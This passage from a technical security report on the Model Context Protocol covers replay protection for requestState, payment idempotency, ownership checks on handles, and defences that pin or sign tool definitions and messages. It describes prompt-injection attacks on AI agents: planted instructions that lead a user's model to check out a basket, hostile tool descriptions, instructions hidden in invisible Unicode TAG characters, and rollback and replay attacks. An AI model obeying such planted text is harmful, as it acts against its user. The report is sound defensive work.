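| Treat a returned `requestState` as input controlled by an attacker | MUST | Blind trust in whatever comes back |
| Protect its integrity if it influences authorization, access to resources or business logic, and reject it if the check fails | MUST | Edited or invented states |
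| Include the logged-in user and check it | SHOULD | One user sending another user's state |
| Include a short expiry time and check it | SHOULD | Use of an old copy |
| Include an identifier for the original request, such as the method and a digest of the main parameters, and check it | SHOULD | Use of the state with a different request |
| Enforce single use on the server where a state may be used at most once | MUST | A second use of a valid copy |

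A server may omit integrity protection only if tampering could cause nothing worse than a failed request. The protected part must include the user, the expiry time and the identifier.

Clients MUST return the state unchanged and MUST NOT inspect it or use it for any other request. An attacker will ignore these rules, so the server can't rely on them.

Each of the three checks marked SHOULD stops a different kind of reuse. If Anna's colleague Ben finds a copy of her state in a log and sends it under his own login, the server rejects it because the state belongs to Anna. If the state expires after ten minutes, state issued at 9:00 is useless after 9:10. The digest is a hash of the original arguments, so if Anna's call named the folder `drafts`, the server rejects the state when it arrives with a call that names `contracts`.

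Roth and McCaffrey's proposal only recommended encryption where tampering was a concern, whereas the final text requires integrity protection for any state that matters. But the proposal required servers to bind user-specific data to the user, which the final text only recommends. A server can therefore comply with every MUST about integrity and still accept Anna's state when Ben sends it.

The official Python kit includes all three recommended checks by default. According to Model Context Protocol's *request_state* reference page, the kit encrypts the state with AES-256-GCM, which also detects changes, and sets it to expire after 600 seconds. It ties the state to the method, the tool, the arguments, the server's name and the user. On a server without a login, there is no user to check, and people who share one application may count as a single user, as with the kit's fix for stolen sessions.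 The default key exists only in a single process, so a service with several machines has to give them a shared key, or one machine will reject states from another.

### Why a valid copy works twice

At 9:00 Anna confirms the deletion, and the server deletes files a, b and c. At 9:05 she restores them from a backup because she still needs them. At 9:07 someone with access to her login sends a copy of her confirmed request with only the JSON-RPC id changed. The server deletes the files again because the HMAC is correct, the request is authenticated as Anna, the ten minutes have not passed and the arguments match the digest.

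These checks depend only on the message, the login and the time, so they give the same result for the second copy as for the first, as long as the state hasn't expired. A shorter expiry time leaves less time for a replay, but also less time for Anna to answer. To recognise a repeat, the server has to remember what it has already accepted, and the Python kit's code keeps no such record. The code puts a nonce in each state, but uses it for encryption, not to detect repeats.

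Körbächer recommends a nonce or redemption identifier for destructive operations, together with a record on the server. It could work like this:

1. When the server pauses the call, it puts a random redemption ID in the protected state.
2. When the state comes back, the server checks it and tries to add the ID to a database that refuses duplicates.
3. If the database accepts the ID, the server deletes the files and stores the result with the ID.
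4. If the ID is already there, the server returns the stored result and deletes nothing.

All the machines must use the same database, and looking up the ID and adding it must be a single operation. Otherwise two machines could receive copies at the same moment and both find the ID unused. The server can remove an ID once the state has expired.

If the server crashes between steps 2 and 3, the ID is marked as used but the files are not deleted. If the server deleted the files before recording the ID, a crash in between could lead to a second deletion. When the data and the record are in the same database, the server can change both in one transaction, so either both changes happen or neither does. Otherwise, the server has to mark the job as unfinished and check what happened before it tries again.

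This brings back some of the storage that the new design was meant to avoid, but only for operations that must not happen twice. The server can instead keep the whole state, send the client only a reference to it, and delete the state when the client first uses the reference.

### Honest retries and idempotency

Most repeated requests are probably not attacks. Suppose Anna's assistant calls `transfer_money` to pay her rent. The bank's server pauses to ask "Pay 900 euros to the landlord?", and Anna agrees. The bank makes the payment, but the connection breaks before the client receives the result. The July 2026 revision no longer lets the server redeliver a lost response, so the client has to send the request again.

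When the connection closes, the client can't tell whether the bank has paid. Under the draft of the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, a server must treat the closed connection as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical. If the payment has already gone through, stopping doesn't reverse it.

The bank may be unable to tell this retry from a malicious replay. Both contain a valid state and Anna's login, and a new JSON-RPC id doesn't indicate an attack, because honest clients must use one too. The bank doesn't need to guess the sender's intention if it makes the payment idempotent, which means that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Reading a balance and setting a daily limit to 500 euros are both idempotent. Paying 900 euros is idempotent only if the server can recognise the second request as the same payment.

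The redemption ID achieves this only if the client sends the same `requestState` again. If the state has expired or the host has lost it, the assistant will start the call from the beginning. The bank will then issue a new state with a new redemption ID, and Anna, thinking the first attempt failed, will confirm again. A unique payment reference among the tool's arguments also catches this repeated payment, as long as the reference stays the same for every attempt.

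| Request | Redemption ID | Payment reference | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's confirmed payment | R1 | rent-october | Pay 900 euros and store the result |
| The same state again, from an honest retry or a replay | R1 | rent-october | Return the stored result |
| A new call after the connection broke | R2 | rent-october | Return the stored result |
| Next month's payment | R3 | rent-november | Pay 900 euros |

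The bank should store references separately for each user, and reject a request that repeats a reference with a different amount or recipient. It also has to keep them much longer than ten minutes, because the assistant might try again the next day. The host's code should create the reference or take it from the invoice, because if the model makes up a new one for each attempt, the bank will treat every attempt as a new payment.

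TinyFish points out that resuming a paused call is itself a retry, and quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". The bank server's code determines whether a second request pays the landlord again.

### Handles in ordinary arguments

A `requestState` is meant for one continuation of one call. For state that lasts longer, such as a shopping basket, the server uses a handle. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, gives an example in which a tool called `create_basket` returns the handle `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model passes it to `add_item` and `checkout` as an ordinary argument. The protocol has no special field for a handle and no rules for its format or lifetime. A handle is meant for repeated use, so a single-use record can't protect it.

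Attackers can exploit handles in three ways:

- **A leaked handle.** Anna pastes her conversation into a support ticket, where Ben finds the handle. He calls `add_item` with it under his own login. If the server looks up the basket by its handle alone, he can change Anna's order.
- **A planted handle.** Ben creates a basket of his own and gets its handle into Anna's conversation through a hostile tool result. Her model puts her shopping, and perhaps her address, into a basket that he can read. Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, describes this kind of substitution with a task ID.
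- **A planted instruction.** Ben leaves text that tells Anna's model to add an item to her own basket and check out. He doesn't need to know the handle, because her model already has it.

An ownership check stops the first two. The Model Context Protocol's undated guide *Security Best Practices* recommends storing each object under the key `<user_id>:<handle>`, as with session IDs. For Ben's request, the server then looks up `ben:bsk_a1b2c3`, which doesn't exist, and Anna's request with the planted handle fails in the same way. The server has to check ownership on every call, because Anna's having created the basket doesn't show that she sent the next request.

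The guide recommends this way of storing handles but does not require it. However, servers MUST NOT treat possession of a handle as authentication, and the same rule applies to session IDs. For servers without a login, which have no owner to check, Alexander advises using handles with at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime.

The ownership check doesn't stop the planted instruction, because the request comes from Anna's client and concerns her own basket. Nor does it help if the server lets users share baskets and Ben has shared his with Anna. In both cases, the host has to show Anna what the call will do before the call runs.

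### Task handles

A task ID is another kind of handle. Under the Tasks extension, a server can return one when a tool call starts a slow job, such as generating a large report. The client then uses the ID to check on the job, provide more input or cancel it. The Model Context Protocol proposal says that servers should tie each task to the caller's authorization. If a server can't do this, the task ID is the only protection. The maintainers removed the request that listed all tasks because, without sessions, a server might have shown one client another client's tasks.

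The security firm Mindgard reports in *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* that the published extension omits one of the proposal's four security points. That point required servers to check who is asking for a task. The official test suite still lists the requirement but excludes it from testing because a tester can't tell from the messages alone whether a server complies. Mindgard thinks the omission was probably an accident.

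The general guide still forbids treating possession of a handle as authentication, but that rule is written for handles passed as tool arguments, and a developer who reads only the Tasks extension may never see it. Servers that run tasks should check ownership on every request that names a task ID, whether or not the extension requires it.

### The claim of a new attack surface

*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026), a VentureBeat article, lists "handle hijacking" among three attack surfaces that the July revision created. The article draws partly on research by Backslash, the security company where Pik works, which sells software to monitor the computers that agents run on. Kale and Pik both argue that sessions provided protection that handles lack.

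The history of sessions doesn't support this. Pik describes the old session as bound to the user, but the earlier guidance only recommended this binding, and the official Python SDK looked up sessions by their ID alone until 2026. Descope, which sells login software, notes that the rule for handles repeats the old rule for binding session IDs to users almost word for word. A stolen handle works on a server that ignores this rule, just as a stolen session ID did.

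Alexander points out that handles were already in use, since the GitHub, Notion and Stripe servers returned identifiers from one tool for use in another. His proposal includes a survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, which a language model sorted into categories. Only 2.5% kept application data under a session ID and would have to move it, most likely to handles, while 90% did not use session IDs at all.

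Session IDs were in a message header that the model never saw, but handles now end up in chat logs, instructions to other agents and text that people copy. Alexander concedes this and calls it "a change in exposure surface, not a new class of vulnerability". He is defending his own proposal, but the flaw in the Python kit supports his claim. Handles are easier to find than session IDs were, so a missing ownership check is now more dangerous.

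`requestState` is a better example of a new risk. Data about an unfinished call used to stay on the server, but now it passes through the client, where it can be edited and copied. Web developers have dealt with similar risks for years, but this one is new to many MCP server developers. Mindgard's finding is also specific to the new design. Neither Kale nor Pik reports a real theft using a handle or an edited state.

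Kale recommends that servers validate handles on every request, as the specification also advises, but plays down protection of the conversation itself. Pik is right to call for both, because a server that validates every handle perfectly will still accept a `checkout` call that a planted instruction caused Anna's model to make.

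## Fingerprints and signatures on tool definitions

An HMAC lets a server detect changes to its own `requestState`. A client that receives tool definitions has a harder problem, because the server that sends them may be the attacker. The client can keep a copy of the definitions the user approved, as the program mcp-context-protector does. Under ETDI, the proposal behind the "Daily Wallpaper" example, the tool's provider also signs each definition. Attested Tool-Server Admission, a newer proposal, instead limits the host to servers that a trusted party has vouched for.

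### Pinning with mcp-context-protector

Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) announced a test version of mcp-context-protector in July 2025. The program is a wrapper that sits between the host and a server and relays their messages, so it works without changes to either. It pins definitions, which means that it stores what the user approved and blocks anything that differs. For the bank's server, the process would go like this:

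1. The user sets up the host to reach the bank's server through the wrapper. At first the wrapper blocks every tool and withholds all descriptions from the host, so the model can't read them.
2. The user runs a review command in a terminal. The wrapper fetches and displays the tool descriptions, the parameter descriptions and the server's instructions, which are general guidance for the model.
3. If the user approves, the wrapper stores this configuration in a file on the user's computer. The tools work once the user has restarted the host.
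4. Later, the wrapper compares what the server sends with the stored configuration.

If the bank then adds `transfer_money` and rewrites the description of `get_balance`, the wrapper withholds both tools until the user has reviewed them, while the bank's other tools keep working. If the server's general instructions change, the wrapper blocks the whole server. This would have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because the user sees any new text before the model does. A prompt at the time of the call appears only after the model has read the text.

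Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector* wrapper checks a server's instructions, tool descriptions and input schemas for changes, but its documentation doesn't mention output schemas or annotations. If a host skips the confirmation prompt for tools annotated as read-only, a server might be able to add that annotation later without triggering a review.

The wrapper compares tool lists when it connects and when the server announces a change. A dishonest server can skip the announcement, so comparing every list before passing it on would be safer.

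The wrapper identifies a server by its web address or launch command, so a changed command counts as a new server that needs approval. This does not solve the Cursor flaw, because the wrapper has to start a local server to read its tool list, and a hostile command would therefore run before the user had reviewed anything. Someone who can edit the configuration file could also remove the wrapper from it.

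### Hashing a definition

mcp-context-protector stores the whole configuration. A client can also store only a hash, which is enough to detect a change but not to show the user what the change was.

Hashing works on bytes, and the same definition can arrive as different bytes. These two lines mean the same thing in JSON, where the order of named fields has no significance:

```json
{"name":"get_balance","description":"Return the balance"}
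{"description":"Return the balance","name":"get_balance"}
```

Their hashes are completely different, so a client that hashed the text as received would report a change when the server had only reordered the fields. To avoid this, the client first converts the definition to a canonical form, for example by sorting the fields alphabetically at every level and removing the spaces between them. The canonical form of the `get_balance` definition at the start of this report is a single line:

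```json
{"description":"Return the current balance of one of the user's accounts","inputSchema":{"properties":{"account":{"type":"string"}},"required":["account"],"type":"object"},"name":"get_balance"}
```

The fingerprint is the hash of this line, usually computed with the standard function SHA-256:

`fingerprint = SHA-256(canonical definition)`

| Later change | Does the fingerprint change? |
|---|---|
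| The server sends the fields in a different order | No |
| The description now asks for the user's card number | Yes |
| The `account` parameter gets a description with an instruction for the model | Yes |
| The server marks the tool as read-only | Yes, if the client includes annotations |
| The server adds `transfer_money` | No, but the new tool has no stored fingerprint |
| The code behind `get_balance` changes | No |

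The fingerprint should cover every field that the model reads or the host acts on. Two of Rashidi's eight techniques show why a hash of the description alone is not enough. One tool had a harmless description, but its only parameter was meant to hold the full conversation, including any API keys. Another ran software tests with default settings that switched off the sandbox, which restricts what a program can do.

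Lists need more care than named fields because their order sometimes matters. The client can sort the names under `required`, since their order has no meaning. But a schema can also use a list to specify that the first item in an array is a date and the second an amount. If the client sorted that list too, two different definitions could have the same fingerprint.

The client must also apply the same rules every time it hashes a definition. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a scanner for MCP registry entries that removed surrounding whitespace before storing hashes but later checked them against hashes of the raw text, which produced 34 false alarms out of 781. Removing too much is also dangerous, because if the client strips invisible characters before hashing, a server can use them to add a hidden instruction without changing the fingerprint.

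### ETDI: the provider signs each version

A fingerprint doesn't show who wrote a definition. ETDI, short for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, adds a signature from the tool's provider.

1. The provider creates a private key and a public key. Clients get the public key with the host application, from a trusted registry or through a certificate system.
2. The provider writes a definition that includes the name, description, schemas, a version number and the permissions the tool needs. It can also include a hash of the interface of the backend, the service behind the tool.
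3. The provider signs the whole definition with the private key.
4. The client checks the signature before showing the tool to the user or the model. If the signature is missing or wrong, the client can hide the tool, warn the user or refuse to call it.
5. The user reviews the definition and its permissions. If the user approves, the client stores the version number, the permissions and a hash of the content.

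When the client receives the definition again, it checks the signature and compares the version and content with its record:

| Version | Content | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Accept |
| Same | Different | Log possible tampering and ask the user again |
| Newer | Any | Ask the user again |
| Older | Any | Log a warning, then allow, warn or block, as the developer decides |

The backend hash is meant to reveal changes that don't appear in the tool definition. A provider might compute it from an OpenAPI specification, a file that lists the requests a web service accepts and the format of its responses. If that interface changes, the hash changes, so the provider has to publish a new version and the user has to approve it.

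Checking the hash would not reliably catch the attack in the paper's example. The altered wallpaper tool searches the user's Documents folder, and it can do this without changing the backend's interface. The provider also computes the hash, so a dishonest provider can keep the old value. The signed permissions allow the tool only to use the internet and change the wallpaper, but they help only if something enforces them. OAuth can deny access to an online account, but it doesn't control which local files a program reads.

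A more elaborate version of ETDI uses an OAuth identity provider, a service that issues signed tokens for each tool and version and can revoke them. The paper also proposes a policy engine, a program that allows or denies each call based on rules about the user, the data and the time. The engine could forbid certain sequences of calls, for example to stop a weak tool from invoking a powerful one. This rule would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because the model never had to call the hostile tool.

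*ETDI* links to a modified version of the official Python SDK to show that the design is feasible. It reports no tests against attacks, error rates or timings, so its security claims rest on reasoning about the design. It acknowledges that the checks cause delays, that providers must manage keys and that the system needs wide adoption.

Trail of Bits thinks ETDI could be a robust solution if that happens, but notes that host and server developers would have to change how they work. Trail of Bits' undated overview, *Model Context Protocol*, lists ETDI as a proposed extension.

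### Attested Tool-Server Admission: a trusted party vouches for the server

In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) describes a system his company, Enclawed, built to let its agent use Google's mail, calendar and file servers safely. The system checks whether the host may use a given server and how sensitive the data can be.

The server publishes a small signed file at a fixed address on its website. The file identifies the server and its publisher, and states the most sensitive level of data that the server may handle, such as "internal" or "confidential". The host's operator decides whose signatures to accept and which levels each signer may vouch for. For the bank's server, the signer could be the user's employer or a company that inspects servers.

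The host makes these checks in order and rejects the server at the first failure:

1. The file is readable and declares that it is for an MCP server.
2. It contains a signature and names the signing key.
3. The key is on the host's trusted list and has not expired.
4. The signer may vouch for the stated level.
5. The signature matches the file.
6. The level is high enough for the data the host wants to send.
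7. If the file lists permitted addresses, the server's address is one of them.

The strict version of Enclawed's software blocks the connection when a check fails. The open version only warns, so the host can still proceed. Both record the decision in a log protected by a chain of hashes, which exposes later deletions.

Approving a server doesn't approve all its tools. The host's operator keeps a list of permitted tools for each server. If the bank adds `transfer_money`, the host refuses to call it until the operator adds it to the list. This restricts only calls, however. Metere writes that the server's tool list still "feeds the model's options", so a hostile description could influence the model even if the host would never call that tool.

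The signed file contains no tool definitions, and the design explicitly leaves it to separate monitoring software to detect changes to them. If the bank's server passes all seven checks and then rewrites the description of `get_balance`, the file remains valid.

Google's servers don't publish such a file. Enclawed skips the seven checks for them and relies on the list of permitted tools and a description of the connection that Enclawed itself has signed. In the paper's main example, the software's own maker provides the attestation.

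### Metere's evaluation and the proposal's status

Enclawed passed all 48 of its automated tests. They included 12 invalid signed files and 31 attempts to get past the list of permitted tools with altered names. While writing these tests, Metere found a flaw in an earlier version, which did not check whether a signed file belonged to the server that presented it.

He then had a language model, Llama 3.2, generate attacks. The software rejected all 27,025 distinct tool names and all 14,378 distinct forged files. These large numbers add little evidence, because the software accepts only exact tool names and the model didn't have a trusted private key. The software would have rejected almost any invented names and signatures. The tests are good evidence that the software applies its rules correctly, but they don't measure how much harm those rules prevent. None of them involved a hostile description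 from a server that had passed the checks.

In a live test with Google's Gmail server, the host allowed a permitted tool and, before sending anything, blocked one that was not on the list.

The paper, dated June 2, 2026, is inconsistent about the proposal's status. According to its limitations section, Metere has not submitted the extension to MCP's maintainers, but its acknowledgements mention a companion Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), number 2809, in the protocol's public repository. The number shows that someone has opened a proposal, but it doesn't mean the maintainers have accepted it.

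### Hostile tools that nobody has changed

The three defences give quite different results on five hard cases.

| Case | mcp-context-protector | ETDI | Attested Tool-Server Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile from the start | The user has to notice | The user has to notice, but knows who signed | Blocks the server unless a trusted signer has vouched for it |
| Stolen signing key | Uses no signing keys | Thief can sign, but the user gets a prompt | Thief can vouch for servers |
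| Old version sent again | May pass if the user once approved it | Depends on the developer's policy | Old signed file still passes |
| New code, same definition | Missed | Missed unless the declared interface changes | Missed |
| Hidden characters | Detects a later addition, but may not display it | Detects a later addition, but may not display it | Does not check descriptions |

If the description of `get_balance` is already hostile when the user approves it, pinning preserves the hostile text. A signature doesn't make the text safer, because a malicious provider can sign it with a valid key. The signature does identify a provider to block or report, as long as the client knows who owns the key.

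Attested Tool-Server Admission has the advantage here because someone other than the user can inspect the server first. Its protection depends on how carefully the signer inspects the server, and the proposal sets no standard for this. A signer who checks only that the publisher is a real company will approve a hostile description from that company.

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) ran a similar pattern search on the code of 14,353 servers in the official MCP registry. The search looked for typical hostile instructions in tool descriptions and found none, which supports Li and Gao's finding that obvious cases are rare.

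### Stolen signing keys

A thief with the bank's ETDI key can sign a hostile version of `get_balance`, and *ETDI* acknowledges that signatures don't prevent impersonation once a key is stolen. The client can still detect the change using its stored hash of the approved version, and it then prompts the user. But the prompt will show a valid signature from the bank, which gives the user a reason to approve. An identity provider can revoke stolen credentials, but only after somebody notices the theft.

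Under Attested Tool-Server Admission, someone who steals a signer's key can vouch for any server up to the level the key allows. The key alone isn't enough to connect a victim to a new server, because the host also needs an entry for the server's address and a list of permitted tools. An attacker who has taken over a server the host already uses doesn't face this obstacle.

Metere lists online revocation of compromised keys as future work. For now, the operator has to remove a compromised key from the trusted list by hand. The strict version locks this list at startup, so the operator would presumably have to restart the host as well.

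mcp-context-protector has no signing keys to steal, although an intruder who can edit its file of approved configurations can approve anything.

### Old signed versions

An attacker can cause harm by replaying a genuine old definition, which is usually called a rollback attack. Suppose version 1 of a bank's `transfer_money` definition specified amounts in cents, and version 2 switched to euros. The bank's server now expects euros, but a malicious gateway sends the client version 1 again. The model writes the rent of 900 euros as 90,000, and the server reads this as 90,000 euros. The gateway didn't have to forge anything, because the bank had signed version 1.

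ETDI detects the lower version number but leaves the response to the developer. Its sample code logs a warning and marks where the developer can add a policy. Without one, the code stores version 1 as the newly approved version and accepts it without asking the user.

mcp-context-protector accepts a server's configuration if it matches any that the user has approved for that server. According to Trail of Bits' documentation, each approval adds a configuration to the file. If the user approved both versions, the wrapper would apparently accept version 1 again.

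A client can close this gap by remembering the highest version it has approved and refusing anything lower. A bank that needs to undo a faulty release can publish the old text again as version 3. Remembering versions doesn't protect a new user, whose client has no record of version 2. The signed definition would also need an expiry date, so that a new user's client eventually rejects version 1 too.

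The signed files in Attested Tool-Server Admission have a version field, but the host doesn't compare it with earlier versions, and the files themselves don't expire. If a signer lowers the bank's server from "confidential" to "internal" after a security incident, the server can keep presenting the old file until the signer's key expires or the operator removes it. Metere lists expiry dates for individual files as future work.

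### Changed code behind an unchanged definition

All three defences would have missed the theft of emails by `postmark-mcp`. For a local server, the client can also pin the program by storing a hash of the installed package and refusing to run a package with a different hash. Kraishan recommends this, along with pinning the web address of remote servers. Among 8,900 registry entries with more than one version, 370 had kept their name but moved to a different host. Most of these moves were surely routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

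A client cannot access a remote server's code to hash it, and the version number that the server reports is a poor substitute. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same test calls to 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools began to give different results, although every server's recorded version stayed the same.

A tool can return a different result even if nobody changed its code. One more tool, which lists the folders a server may open, gave a different answer because the researchers' computer had changed, and they left it out of the count. Repeated test calls can give the host a reason to look more closely, but a malicious server can still pass by behaving well during the tests.

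### Characters that the reviewer can't see

The invisible characters in Rashidi's experiment come from Unicode's TAG block, a set of counterparts to ordinary letters originally meant for labelling the language of a text. His simple keyword filter missed the hidden instruction too, because the instruction contained none of the ordinary letters the filter searched for.

A signature doesn't protect against hidden text, because it confirms only that the provider wrote these exact characters, including the invisible ones. Pinning can detect hidden text that an attacker adds after approval, because the bytes and the fingerprint change. But the old and new descriptions look identical in the review, so the user is likely to assume a false alarm and approve.

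mcp-context-protector deals with a related trick. Terminals obey ANSI codes, which are sequences of characters that change colours, move the cursor or erase text, and an attacker can use them to hide part of a description. During a review, the wrapper replaces the character that starts each sequence with the letters "ESC", so the user can see it. Trail of Bits' documentation describes this only for ANSI codes, so characters from the TAG block may remain invisible.

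Rashidi argues that signatures and an accurate approval view are both needed because neither can replace the other. The host therefore still needs his check for invisible characters even when the signature is valid. Some invisible characters have legitimate uses, such as in emoji and some writing systems, so the host can flag those and refuse only characters that have no place in a tool description.

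### How often honest definitions change

Prompting users about every change protects them only if prompts are rare enough for them to read. Trail of Bits warns that a company with a large API might update its MCP server whenever the API changes, and that users may then miss signs of an attack or stop using the wrapper.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of actual tool definitions. It covers 9,273 versions of 515 servers, about 18 each. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first version and removed 22.1%. New tools and rewritten descriptions were the most common changes in the packages on npm. The maintainers' statement that most servers never change their tools therefore does not hold across releases, though it may be true of a running server.

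These figures don't show how many prompts a user would get in a month. Two studies of the official registry give a better idea of the pace, although the registry stores no tool definitions, only a short description of each server and details such as its address and packages.

| Study | What changed | Period | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharti | Any part of the registry record | 30 days | 11.9% |
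| Bharti | The short description | 30 days | 3.3% |
| Kraishan | Description, packages or address | Across versions, up to 11 months | 51.1% |
| Kraishan | The short description | Across versions, up to 11 months | 36.4% |

Kraishan's figures are higher partly because they cover a longer period and include only servers with more than one published version. Of the servers that changed, half first changed on the day they were published, so a review at installation can be out of date within hours.

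If tool definitions changed as often as whole registry records, a user with ten servers could expect about one of them to change in a month, and a company with 200 servers about 24. Reviewing those changes would be tolerable for one person and a regular task for a security team. But Bharti found that three-quarters of the servers never changed in 89 days, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. A user who relies on one of the active servers could therefore get review prompts far more often.

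Hashing every definition takes so little compute that there is no need to recheck only the servers that have changed before. When Bharti simulated that approach with the 5% of servers most likely to change, it caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed, and it could not have ranked new servers at all. The main constraint is the attention of the person who reads the changes.

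A client can reduce the work of reviewing changed tool definitions by ignoring changes in field order and highlighting the words that differ. It could also accept new versions automatically if a trusted provider has signed them, but then a dishonest provider, or anyone who stole the provider's key, could send the model a malicious description without review.

Trail of Bits recommends that organisations with frequently changing servers have security engineers review changes centrally. The engineers could sign each definition they approve with the company's key, and employees' clients could reject any definition without that signature. Hundreds of employees would then rely on one careful review instead of each doing a hurried one, and someone who stole the provider's key would still have to get a hostile definition past the engineers. However, employees would have to wait for approval before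 using a new or updated tool, and a single mistaken approval would affect everyone in the company.

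## Signing every message: the MCPS draft and the AttestMCP experiment

A client that pins definitions can detect a change to the description of `get_balance`, but not a change to the balance that the tool returns. Two proposals protect every message between client and server. MCPS, an Internet-Draft, adds a digital signature to each message, while AttestMCP, a research prototype, adds an HMAC along with several other defences. Unlike TLS encryption, a signature stays attached to a message after a gateway decrypts it or a program stores it.

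### The signed fields in MCPS

Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, adds one field, `mcps`, to each JSON-RPC message in either direction and leaves the rest unchanged. A bank's signed response might look like this, with the long values shortened:

```json
{
  "mcps": {
    "version": "1.0",
    "passport_id": "ap_7c1e...",
    "timestamp": "2026-10-09T09:00:00Z",
    "nonce": "91f3a6...",
    "signature": "pX2k..."
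  },
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
  "result": { "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "Household account: 2,140.00 EUR" }
  ] }
}
```

The server first puts the message, without the `mcps` field, into a canonical form. The draft uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), a published set of rules that also covers details such as whether to write 1.0 or 1. The server then hashes the result and signs four values together:

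`message_hash = SHA-256(JCS(message))`

`signature = Sign(private key, JCS({message_hash, nonce, passport_id, timestamp}))`

The signature algorithm is ECDSA with the P-256 curve, which is common in web and government software. The hash covers the whole message, so changing the balance, the JSON-RPC id or, in a request, the tool's name or arguments invalidates the signature. HTTP headers are outside the message, so the signature doesn't protect them.

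The sender can also sign a fifth value, which both ends derive from their TLS connection. A copy of the message then fails verification on any other connection.

### The time window and the nonce record

The receiver checks the timestamp first. By default, it rejects messages more than 300 seconds old and allows another 60 seconds for inaccurate clocks. An operator can set the window from 30 seconds to an hour.

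The nonce is 16 random bytes. The receiver must reject any nonce it has seen before and must remember each one for at least the length of the window plus the clock allowance.

The record has to store nonces rather than whole messages, because anyone can turn a valid ECDSA signature into a second valid signature for the same message without the private key. A copy with the second signature would not match a record of whole messages, so it would be accepted as new. The draft also requires signers to use only one of the two signature forms.

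The receiver needs to look up and record a nonce in a single operation, as with the redemption IDs for paused calls, but the draft doesn't require this. The receiver looks up the nonce near the start but stores it only after verifying the signature, so two copies of a message that arrive together could both pass.

### Agent passports and signed tools

MCPS puts the sender's public key in an "agent passport", a signed file that also contains the agent's name, an expiry date and an origin (a web address). "Agent" here means the software at either end, so the bank's server has a passport too. A trust authority, which any organisation can set up, issues and signs the passports.

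The draft defines five levels of trust:

| Level | Requirements |
|---|---|
| L0 | None. A passport that an agent signed for itself always counts as L0 |
| L1 | Signed messages and a passport from any trust authority |
| L2 | As L1, but from an authority that the receiver trusts |
| L3 | As L2, plus signed tool definitions and proof that the agent controls its web address |
| L4 | As L3, plus authentication of both sides, a check for withdrawn passports and a security audit by the authority |

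L1 is ambiguous. It accepts a passport from any authority, but another rule requires treating a passport as L0 unless it leads back to an authority the receiver trusts. If the first rule applies, an attacker can reach L1 by setting up their own authority.

The client must check that the origin in the server's passport matches the address it connected to. This stops a fraudster from using a passport for his own site to impersonate the bank. A client's passport must likewise match the address of the server that receives it, so an assistant connected to ten servers at different addresses needs ten passports. The draft is meant to work with local servers too, but doesn't specify what origin a program without a web address should use.

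A tool's author can sign the tool's name, description and input schema, along with the author's own origin. The client pins the hash of the first definition it receives and need not ask the user. If the hash later changes, the client by default prompts the user at L1 and L2 and refuses the change at L3 and L4. The author's signature doesn't cover the output schema or the annotations. It also leaves out the date of signing, and there is no version number, so it doesn't protect a new client against a rollback attack.

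### An individual draft with few changes since March

Sharif submitted the first version on March 14, 2026 and the second on August 21. The two texts appear to differ only in their dates and version number. The August text still contains the March version's expiry date in one place. Its list of changes, which includes the signature format and passport size limits, was already in the March version.

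Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless the author submits a new version, so the August submission mainly kept the proposal from expiring. The first page is marked "Standards Track" because the author intends the draft to become a standard. The record for Sharif's March version lists it as an individual draft with no publication stream and no responsible director at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Neither the IETF nor MCP's maintainers have adopted the draft as a standard.

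The August version also doesn't fit the current protocol. It has the client and server exchange passports and agree on a trust level during MCP's `initialize` handshake. Descope notes that the July 2026 revision removed this handshake. The draft is dated more than three weeks after that revision, and its examples use the March 2025 one. To work with the current revision, MCPS would need another way to deliver passports, such as sending one with every request.

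### A balance from 09:00 presented again at 09:04

Suppose the bank correctly reports a balance of 2,140 euros at 09:00 on Friday. At 09:02 the user spends 2,000 euros by card. At 09:04 the assistant asks for the balance again before paying 900 euros in rent. The balance is now 140 euros, but someone who controls a gateway delivers the signed response from 09:00.

With a signature alone, the client accepts it, because the bank did write this message and nobody has altered it.

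The timestamp doesn't help either under the default settings, because the message is 240 seconds old and the limit is 300. With a 30-second window, the message would be too old, even with the 60-second clock allowance. A short window doesn't penalise slow tools, since the server sets the timestamp when it signs the finished response, but both clocks must be reasonably accurate.

The client can use its nonce record to detect the replay if it received the response at 09:00 and still has the nonce. It won't have the nonce if the gateway withheld the response the first time, or if the client kept its record in memory and has since restarted. A second client on the user's phone may have its own record, which doesn't include the nonce. That client would then accept the response, because the signed response doesn't name the client it was meant for.

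In MCPS, only the JSON-RPC id ties a response to its request. If the first call had id 2 and the second has id 3, the client can reject the old response. But many clients count ids up from a low number and start again after a restart. If the user restarted the assistant at 09:03, the new call may have id 2 again and the nonce record may be empty. The old balance then passes every default check in the draft.

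The server can link a response to its request more reliably by signing the response together with a hash of the complete request, including the client's nonce. The request at 09:04 has a new nonce and therefore a new hash, so the 09:00 response doesn't match. The hash also covers the arguments, so an attacker can't present the balance of a savings account as the answer to a question about the household account.

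| What the client receives | Signature alone | Signature and 5-minute limit | Signature and nonce record | Signature and request hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,800 euros, altered on the way | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Monday's response on Friday | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects if the record goes back that far | Rejects |
| The 09:00 response again at 09:04 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
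| The 09:00 response, withheld until 09:04 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| A new response to another client's request | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
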